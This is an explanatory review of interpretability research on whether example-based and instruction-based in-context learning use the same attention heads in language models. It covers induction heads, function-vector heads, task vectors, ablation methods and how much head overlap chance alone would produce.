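# Whether Different Kinds of In-Context Learning Share Internal Circuitry

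## In-context learning, attention heads and what it means to share a circuit

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's use of information in its prompt to perform a task, without any change to its weights. An example-based prompt gives solved cases before the query, as in "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:". An instruction-based prompt states the task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt". A capable model continues both with "Cairo". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, start from this pair of prompts, which share only the final query. The question is whether the model uses the same parts to produce "Cairo" in both cases or different ones.

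Behaviour alone cannot show whether examples and instructions work through the same mechanism. Davidson and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on about fifty simple tasks of this sort. It answered 82 percent of queries correctly after ten examples, 82 percent after the best instruction for each task, and 13 percent with neither. Either one shared mechanism or two separate ones could produce those scores. The distinction matters for monitors that read a model's internals to identify which task it has inferred. If examples and instructions leave different traces, a monitor built on one kind of trace may miss the other.

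### Kinds of in-context learning

The simplest kind of in-context learning is continuing a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", a model raises the probability of "C". To do this, it only has to find the earlier "B" and copy what came next, without inferring a task. Researchers call the attention heads that do this induction heads.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides learning from examples into two abilities, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels, but not which label goes with which input, to identify a mapping it already knows. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. Changing the labels separates the two abilities. Assigning labels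 at random makes the pairing uninformative, so the model can only use task recognition. Replacing the labels with meaningless symbols preserves the pairing but removes the clue that the label words give about the task.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study a clear case of task learning. Their prompts label sentences "foo" or "bar". Sentences about a cold soup and a rude waiter get "bar", and one about an evening with old friends gets "foo". Pretraining could not have taught the model what these labels mean here, so it must learn this from the prompt.

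The list ending in "Egypt:" is closer to recognition, since the capitals were in the model's training data, but it isn't a pure case. When Davidson and colleagues shuffled the answers among the ten examples, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 82 to 20 percent. Either correct pairs provide a lot of information even when the mapping is familiar, or wrong pairs mislead the model. Probably both happen, in proportions that vary by task.

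Following an instruction involves no solved examples, and not everyone counts it as ICL. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a broad definition that includes instructions and even role prompts, such as introducing a translation as the work of a masterful French translator. Gao and Gao leave instructions out of scope. A paper that reports a mechanism for in-context learning may therefore have examined only one of these abilities.

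### What an attention head does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the sum of the starting vector and everything the model's components have added so far. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

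A head computes three kinds of vector from the residual stream. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much each position's value contributes when the head averages the values. The head then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

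The two Egypt prompts give a head different words to attend to. With the instruction, a query at the last position could match the key at the word "capital" and copy information about capitals to that position. The list of examples contains no such word, so a head would have to extract the same idea from "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris", or from the relation between each city and its country. Different heads might well handle the two prompts, and their results might well converge later in the network.

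Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, for a total of 672. Both come in a base version, trained mainly to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, post-training improved Llama-3.1-8B's scores more on prompts with instructions than on prompts with examples. The average score rose from 77 to 85 percent with instructions, using the five best for each task, and from 82 to 85 percent with examples.

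A circuit, in this literature, is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that jointly produces some behaviour.

### Removing, copying and decoding

Ablation removes a head's contribution to see what the model loses. The crude way is to set the head's output to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) relay a warning in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that zero may lie far outside the values later layers normally receive, so the model can break even when the head was unimportant. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many prompts, which removes what is specific to the current prompt and keeps the rest. Removing any component by either method does some harm, so an ablation result needs a control. Gao and Gao compare each named set of heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

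Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of prompts like "Egypt:" correctly without examples and 80 percent with them. If copying one head's output from the runs with examples into the runs without them raises the score to 45 percent, that head has recovered (45 − 10)/(80 − 10), or half, of the difference. Patching can mislead if the copied activation contains the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, guard against this by patching an average over many prompts, which carries information about the task and not the answer "Cairo".

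Vocabulary decoding, often called the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if the model's computation had ended there. Applied to a head's output, it gives a ranked list of words. Yang and colleagues found a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose top words are forms of "cities" when the task is naming capitals and forms of "companies" when the task is naming a product's maker. This evidence is suggestive but correlational. Barez and colleagues point out that decoded words show at most what information is recoverable from an activation, and later layers may never use that information. Decoding can also miss information that is present, because a middle layer may hold it in a format that the unembedding matrix turns into nonsense.

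### Four senses of sharing

With these tools, a claim that two abilities "share a circuit" can mean any of the following:

- Shared selection: a procedure for ranking heads picks the same ones for both abilities.
- Shared content: what the heads write under one prompt works when patched into the other.
- Shared dependence: ablating the heads harms both abilities.
- Shared later machinery: the prompts engage different heads early on, but the same later components turn the result into an answer.

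An invented model with four heads shows how these differ. Head A works on example-based prompts, where it reads the listed capitals and writes a vector meaning roughly "name the capital". Head B works on instruction-based prompts and writes the same vector after reading the word "capital". Head C, in a later layer, combines that vector with the model's stored information about Egypt and writes "Cairo". Head D is in an early layer and attends to the first token on every prompt, and every later layer relies on its output.

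A search for the heads that set the task finds head A when the prompt gives examples and head B when it gives instructions, so the two sets don't overlap. But both prompts go through C, and counting shared heads doesn't show that A and B write the same thing. Ablating D ruins both abilities, even though D carries no information about capitals.

In a modified version of the model, A handles both kinds of prompt. After an instruction it still writes "capital wanted", but after examples it writes a signal meaning "use the pairs listed above". The search returns A both times, so the overlap is perfect. But patching A's example signal into an instruction-based prompt does nothing useful, because that prompt has no list of pairs.

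Real models contain counterparts of head D. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring components and 5.4 under the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, fourteen MLP blocks and three heads appeared in all six circuits, and one of those heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text token as to the body of the prompt. Because these circuits consist so largely of MLP blocks, sets made up only of heads may well be more task-specific. Still, damage to several ICL tasks from the same ablation is weak evidence of a common ICL mechanism unless some unrelated task survives that ablation.

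Heavy overlap also doesn't guarantee that one circuit can replace another. Hanna and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by running one task's circuit on another task, while replacing the activations on every connection outside the circuit with activations from altered prompts. The circuits for two of their tasks, naming a capital's country and naming a word's category, had a Jaccard index of 0.58 (the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits). On a scale where a task's own circuit scores 1, the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, and the capital circuit scored 0.2 on categories. The category circuit scored higher partly because it was much larger.

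Two tasks can use the same components but different connections between them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pairs of tasks shared substantially more components than connections. Some of that gap arises because a model has far more connections than components, so two selections of connections are less likely to overlap.

### How much overlap chance produces

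Many published comparisons mainly count the heads that two sets share, so it helps to know how many they would share by chance. Suppose one procedure selects k of a model's N heads, and a second set of k heads is chosen at random. Each head in the random set has probability k/N of also being in the selected set, so the expected number in common is k²/N.

For k = 20 and N = 1,024, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the expected overlap is 400/1,024, or about 0.4 heads. In Llama-3.2-3B it is about 0.6. The overlap between random sets follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues use to test overlaps for significance. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 share no heads about two times in three, and four or more roughly once in 2,400 draws.

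Four shared heads out of twenty would therefore be ten times the chance level, but would still leave sixteen heads in each set of twenty unshared. Authors can truthfully describe the same count as "far more than chance" or "mostly distinct". Different units add to the confusion, because four out of twenty is an overlap of 20 percent but only 0.11 on the Jaccard index.

The formula also assumes that every head is equally likely to be selected, which understates the overlap expected by chance and so favours claims of a shared mechanism. If a selection procedure favours only about 200 heads in the middle layers, chance alone gives an overlap of two heads. Overlap also depends on the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the ten most important heads for two tasks, one about the colours of objects and one about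 who receives something in a sentence. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL.

The choice of selection procedure may matter most. When Li and Subramani scored the same task with two different methods, the circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on the Jaccard index, while circuits for two different tasks, both scored with one of the methods, overlapped by 0.56. Work on ICL has the same problem. To build a function vector (a sum of head outputs that triggers a task), Davidson and colleagues rank heads by how far they restore correct answers in an uninformative prompt. Yang and colleagues instead pick heads by the words they decode to, and the two groups disagree on whether examples and instructions share heads.

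## How induction heads and function-vector heads work

Most methods for selecting the heads behind in-context learning are based on two tests, and a head could pass one and fail the other. To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence that repeats and look for heads that copy from its earlier occurrence. To find function-vector (FV) heads, they insert a head's average output on a task into a prompt with useless examples and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads that raise it most are FV heads.

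### The two-layer induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "A B" and, some way further on, "A" again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together to predict "B":

1. At the position of "B", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at this position now holds two facts: this token is "B", and "A" came before it.
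2. At the second "A", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. Its keys read from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "B" encodes "A". Query and key match, and the head puts most of its attention on "B".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "B" into the residual stream at the second "A". The unembedding matrix turns this into a higher score for "B" as the next token.

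A single layer can't do this. A head's attention score depends only on the information at the two positions, and until an earlier head has acted, the position of "B" contains no information about "A". Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two or more layers and none in ordinary one-layer models. They also saw signs in GPT-2 of at least one other way to build the circuit, in which the early head finds the previous "A" and copies its position to the current "A", and the induction head then attends one place after that position.

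The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because it compares tokens rather than storing a list of pairs. It can also make predictions worse. Near the start of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once a model has developed induction heads, it predicts "Potter" less well than it did before, because it puts more probability on another "Dursley".

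Exact copying fails on the list of capitals that ends in "Egypt:". The last token is a colon, and the earlier colons came before "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris". A head that matched only the colon would raise the scores of those three names, which are capitals but not Egypt's. To produce "Cairo", the model needs either a looser form of matching or a different kind of head.

### Scoring a head for induction

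Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two scores measured on random tokens. For the prefix-matching score, they generate 25 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times. The score is the average share of attention that the head gives, at each token, to the tokens that followed that same token in earlier copies. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score a few hundredths at most. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a plausible next word for some other reason.

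The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. An induction head must both match prefixes and copy. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, meaning they attended to the right token but made it less likely. A ranking based on attention alone would count these as induction heads.

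### The 2022 case for induction heads as the main source of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant something broader than accuracy on example-based prompts. They measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in a long text, which can be called the token-loss difference:

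token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, taking a geometric average. (Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their own score is negative.)

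They analysed 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short window. The ordinary one-layer models formed no induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed small.

To test whether the correlation was causal, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture of small models so that each head's key at a position was a learned mixture of that position's key and the previous one's. This gives a head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models also went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

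Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time in models of up to six layers. In attention-only models, this gave strong causal evidence that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, ablating induction heads also reduced the difference, but interactions between heads and MLP blocks can make a single ablation hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues therefore took this result as firm evidence that induction heads contribute to the difference, but only suggestive evidence that they account for most of it.

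Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models. Their argument for those models is mostly correlational, resting on the timing of the jump in in-context learning, the resemblance to small models and a few examples of individual heads. They also raise another explanation for the timing, which is that the jump may mark the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Other kinds of heads that depend on earlier layers would then form at the same time, and could account for much of a large model's in-context learning.

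A single induction head can serve both literal copying and a looser kind of matching. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens and also took part in a small classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination, as in "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". At the colon, the head gave about 65 percent of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category. Another induction head, with a score of 0.85, attended from a sentence in one language to the word in another language's version whose equivalent should come next. But these are a few hand-picked heads, and without ablations it's unclear how much the model's answers depended on them.

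The token-loss difference is also a poor measure of learning from examples. After the jump, it is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although large models are much better at learning tasks from examples. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, before the measurement starts. Evidence that induction heads produce the token-loss difference is therefore not enough to determine which heads a large model uses to answer "Egypt:".

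### The parts of the induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two images, each followed by its label, then a third image from one of the same two classes, which the model had to label. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model could succeed only by reading the context.

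Accuracy first stalled at about 50 percent, when the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in view but not which one. It then rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues break the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content forward.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
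4. It matches the query to the key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

To find out which steps hold back the others, they fixed some activations, from the start of training, at the values a finished circuit would produce. The model then had to learn only the remaining steps. Supplying a perfect version of step 1 changed little. Supplying everything the first layer does shortened the jump from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. When they supplied all the matching steps and left the model to learn only copying, the loss fell smoothly.

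From this they conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), matching (the query and key half of step 3, plus step 4), and copying (the value half of step 3, plus step 5).

A toy model shows why three parts that each learn smoothly on their own can together produce a sudden drop in loss. Let a, b and c stand for the strength of each part, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². (Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers show the same effect.) Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If b and c are both 0.1, this rate is at most about a hundredth of the rate if both were 1. All three parts therefore start slowly. As each one grows, it speeds up the other two, and the loss suddenly drops. If b and c are fixed at 1, a approaches 1 at a rate proportional to the remaining gap.

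The parts also respond to different features of the training data. Adding more character classes slowed only matching, while adding more labels slowed only copying. This is some reason to treat an "induction head" as a combination of skills, any of which another circuit might reuse separately.

Singh and colleagues also found that the induction heads were highly redundant. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker ones compensated. Yet the model reached 98 percent accuracy with that head as the only active one in the second layer. Previous-token heads were redundant too, and each could feed several induction heads. Ablating one head at a time would have suggested that almost none of these heads mattered. The experiment used tiny models and one synthetic task, but redundancy could also mislead any study that removes single heads and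 finds no effect.

### How to extract a function vector

An induction head is defined by a known algorithm, whereas researchers identify FV heads only by their effect on the model's answers. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a cruder experiment on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many example-based prompts for antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 in a prompt containing only a new word, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time. The residual stream evidently held information about the task, so they looked for the heads that put it there.

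Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each task, collect 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts.
2. Make 25 uninformative prompts per task by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that a prompt might include "Japan: Santiago" and "Chile: Paris".
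3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this gain over the shuffled prompts and over all tasks. Rank the heads by the result and keep the top few.
5. For any given task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is that task's function vector.

The gain in step 3 is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of head h on a shuffled prompt p:

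CIE(h, p) = P(right answer | p, with h's output replaced by its average) − P(right answer | p)

Todd and colleagues use the function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The selected heads are in several layers, so adding their outputs at one layer assumes that nearby layers represent information in much the same way.

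Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 20 of the 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used the same heads for every task, so only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. Because step 1 averages over many prompts, the vector contains little information about individual answers such as "Cairo".

This example uses invented numbers to show the calculation for one head. On a shuffled list ending in "Egypt:", the model assigns "Cairo" a probability of 0.10. Inserting head H's average output raises the probability to 0.16, a gain of 0.06. On a list ending in "Kenya:", it raises the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.20 to 0.22, a gain of 0.02. If these were the only two prompts, H's average effect on capitals would be 0.04. The table compares H with a second invented head, K, over three tasks.

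| Head (invented) | Capitals | Antonyms | Past tense | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| K | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

H ranks above K, although K has more than twice as much effect on capitals. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many tasks over heads that specialise in one. A study that ranks heads separately for each task could therefore select a different set, even with the same formula.

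Because the answers are shuffled, heads score well mainly by carrying the relation between each input and its output, which shuffling destroys. A shuffled list of capitals still shows the format and makes clear that the answers are capital cities, so a head that supplies only this information adds little.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a way to select heads without shuffled prompts. The method measures how far a head's output on a task departs from a predicted average, and builds the function vector from those departures. It takes one run of the model per prompt. When prompts were redrawn for the same task, seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same.

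### What function vectors do

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, countries' capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy with and without the vector.

| Model | Query alone | Query plus FV | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
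| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model already answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, adding the vector to the query alone gave 46.1 percent in GPT-J and 74.2 percent in Llama 2.

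The vectors also worked in text that wasn't a list of examples. GPT-J almost never completed a sentence such as 'The word "x", means' with an antonym, but it did so 55.2 percent of the time with the antonym vector added. This is evidence of shared content, but it doesn't show that the model produces the same vector on its own when a prompt describes the task in words. Davidson and colleagues later studied that question by extending the procedure to instructions.

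A function vector seems to start a computation that later layers carry out. Its effect drops to nearly zero when Todd and colleagues add it in the last layers, where little processing remains. A vector that simply raised the scores of certain words should still work there. The later layers must also do something different depending on the word, because adding a fixed vector v to a word's representation can't produce antonyms in both directions. If "big" + v equaled "small" and "small" + v equaled "big", v would have to be zero.

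Decoding the vectors into vocabulary reveals only part of what they encode. The vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" and other capitals, but the one for English to French decodes to nonsense. Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that matched the top 100 decoded words of each real one. The artificial vector for capitals reached 58.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for the real one, and the one for antonyms reached 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent. The top decoded words therefore don't capture most of what makes the antonym vector work, and a method that picks heads by their decoded words could miss heads that matter for such tasks.

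Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to produce a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make a model name the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60 percent of the time with this vector, compared with 32 percent when given ten ordinary examples. The same method failed for antonyms, where accuracy was 7 percent with the combined vector and 25 percent with the examples. For at least some tasks, then, the vector represents which item to select partly separately from how to transform it.

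The ten FV heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which looks like induction. But when Todd and colleagues gave the model other text with repeated tokens, only some of these heads showed the induction pattern.

### Task vectors

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a related effect without selecting any heads. Their task vector is the entire residual stream at one layer, taken from the last token of a prompt with examples. They use it to replace the vector at the same layer in a prompt that has only a query. A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, and researchers add it to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

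Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) later reused the method in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They ran 100 prompts with 60 examples each, took the vector at the final "=" sign, and inserted it at the "=" sign of a prompt with no examples. They chose the layer separately for each task.

Hendel and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on giving the last item of a list. They report 98 percent accuracy with the task vector, 100 percent with the examples themselves, and 9 percent with neither. For capitals, accuracy was 58 percent with the task vector and 82 percent with the examples.

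These results show that a single vector from a middle layer can hold most of what a model has learned from the examples. They provide much less evidence about which heads are responsible, because the residual stream contains the output of every head and MLP block up to that layer. Two kinds of prompt could produce similar task vectors through entirely different heads. The function-vector procedure is more informative about whether heads are shared.

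### How single examples contribute

Averaging over a hundred prompts hides how the examples within one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, selected FV heads by the procedure of Todd and colleagues, but then summed their outputs on one prompt at a time. To isolate the contribution of a single example, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query. They then tried to rebuild the full function vector v from the separate contributions v₁ to vₙ:

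v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each position in the prompt gets its own weight w, which must be the same for every prompt in the batch. A head's output is always a weighted average of what it reads, but the attention weights normally change from prompt to prompt, so a fixed set of weights was not guaranteed to fit.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the rebuilt vector closely matched the real one for prompts with three, five and ten examples. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and the weights explained at least 87.5 percent of the variance. Adding the rebuilt vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the real one gave. In a smaller check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the match was mostly looser, and the weights explained between 69 and 90 percent of the variance.

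Much of this agreement comes from what all examples of a task share. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vector using contributions from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity often still reached 0.80 to 0.85. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" evidently contribute nearly the same thing, and the particular examples in the prompt account for the remaining improvement.

Examples don't all count equally, though. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some examples fit two tasks. "let: let" could be an example of the past tense or of simply copying the word, while "make: made" can only be the past tense. They then compared the normal model with one in which the examples couldn't read each other. With five examples, of which only the second and fourth settled the task, the weights were as follows:

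| Example | 1 | 2 (settles the task) | 3 | 4 (settles the task) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples can't read each other | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When information couldn't pass between examples, the last example had the largest weight. In the normal model, the two informative examples outweighed the others. The function-vector heads' attention showed a similar shift. In prompts with ten examples, the three informative ones received 61 percent of these heads' attention to examples in the normal model, but 32 percent when information couldn't pass between examples, close to the 30 percent expected from an even split.

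Letting the examples attend to each other might improve the function vector by helping the FV heads attend to better examples, or by adding better information to the examples' representations. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by taking queries and keys from one version of the model and values from the other. They tried 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and arrangement. Better attention raised the function vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 of them, and better content did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither raised accuracy by that much in 48 of 90 combinations.

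Function-vector (FV) heads depend on earlier components that compare the examples with each other. An instruction-based prompt has no examples to compare or add up, so different components may well prepare the information in that case.

### Heads that write against the right answer

Todd and colleagues' procedure keeps the heads with the largest positive effect, so it reveals little about heads that respond to the task but have a negative effect. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both kinds in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The question is important partly because, as Wang notes, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that FV heads matter more than induction heads for accuracy on example-based prompts.

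Each prompt contained four examples of a hidden rule about two digits, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by two new digits. The rules were either comparisons, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, or divisibility tests, such as whether their sum is a multiple of 3. Testing three models on each of these two families of rules gave six settings.

Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the answer either depended on the labels in the examples or was large overall. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how much of the change in the answer passed directly from each head to the output. Heads that pushed towards the right label were "writers", and heads that pushed away from it were "cancellers". Across the six settings there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task in which it qualified.

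Wang then ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting. Zeroing the writers' output lowered accuracy in all six settings, by 0.6 to 23.4 percentage points. Zeroing the cancellers' output raised it in all six, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Ablating both groups together can hide their effects. In Pythia-410M on the comparison rules, removing the writers reduced the right label's lead over the wrong one by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, but removing both left it almost unchanged.

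However, the models were poor at the task, with accuracy between 54.6 and 60.8 percent before any ablation and only two possible answers. In models this close to guessing, some cancellers may be promoting a wrong rule that also fits the examples, and a model that had mastered the task might not have those cancellers. The accuracy results also depend on the kind of ablation. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy on the divisibility rules went up, although the average lead of the right label still shrank.

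A head's role can also change with the task. The cancellers that Wang found in Pythia-410M on the comparison rules supported the right answer on antonyms, where removing them lowered that answer's score by 1.56. If a head has effects of opposite sign in different tasks, averaging over tasks, as Todd and colleagues do, could place it near zero. Wang did not run Todd and colleagues' procedure on the same models, so it is unknown how many of the heads it selects are cancellers on some tasks.

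Ranking heads by the size of their effect, whatever its direction, doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can favour cancellers on one family of rules and writers on another. When Wang took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting, the selection on the comparison rules included 9 of the 14 known cancellers and 1 of the 27 known writers. On the divisibility rules, it included 1 of the 13 known cancellers and 16 of the 27 known writers.

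## Whether induction heads and function-vector heads are the same mechanism

At the end of a list of examples, induction heads and FV heads both tend to attend to the answers in earlier examples, so they could be the same heads identified by two different tests. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in twelve models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They concluded that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct, and that FV heads matter more for answering example-based prompts.

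### How far the two sets overlap

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score (its attention to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats) and an FV score (how much its average output restores correct answers in shuffled prompts). They took the top 2 percent of heads on each score. In seven of the twelve models, the two sets had no heads in common. In the other five, they shared between 5 and 15 percent.

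These percentages represent very few heads. The top 2 percent of Llama 2's 1,024 heads is about 20 heads, so a 5 percent overlap is one head, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance. In four of the twelve models, the top 2 percent is at most three heads. The overlaps are small enough to rule out that both scores select the same heads, but most of these models have too few heads in the top 2 percent to tell whether the overlap differs from chance.

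In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads were at a similar percentile for FV score. A randomly chosen head would be at the 50th percentile on average. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical FV head would rank between about 50th and 100th for induction, which is outside the top 20 but far above most heads. So the two scores are correlated, even though the heads that score highest on one rarely score highest on the other.

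The heads also differ in where they are. Induction heads are mostly in early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper.

### Ablation with exclusion

To find out which heads the models depend on, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. The FV scores they used to choose heads came from 26 other tasks.

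They first removed heads in order of score. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, removing FV heads and removing induction heads became about equally harmful.

The correlation between the scores offers an explanation. Ablating the top 10 percent of heads by induction score removes everything above the 90th percentile, and many of the best FV heads are in that range. Some of the damage from "removing induction heads" may really come from removing FV heads. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion:

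1. Rank all heads by induction score and, separately, by FV score. Mark the top 2 percent on each ranking.
2. Go down the induction ranking, skipping every head marked as a top FV head, until the chosen number of heads is reached.
3. Ablate those heads and measure accuracy.
4. Do the same with the roles reversed, going down the FV ranking and skipping the top induction heads.
5. Compare both results with the effect of ablating the same number of random heads.

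Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and 12 of its top 20 FV heads are also among its top 100 induction heads. Ablating the top 100 induction heads without exclusion would remove more than half of the top FV heads. With exclusion, the ablation skips those 12 and removes the next 12 heads in the induction ranking that are not top FV heads, so the model still loses 100 heads but keeps all 20 top FV heads.

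This changed the result for induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it a lot. The gap widened as models got larger. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. The version of the paper published at ICML concludes that few-shot learning is "driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models".

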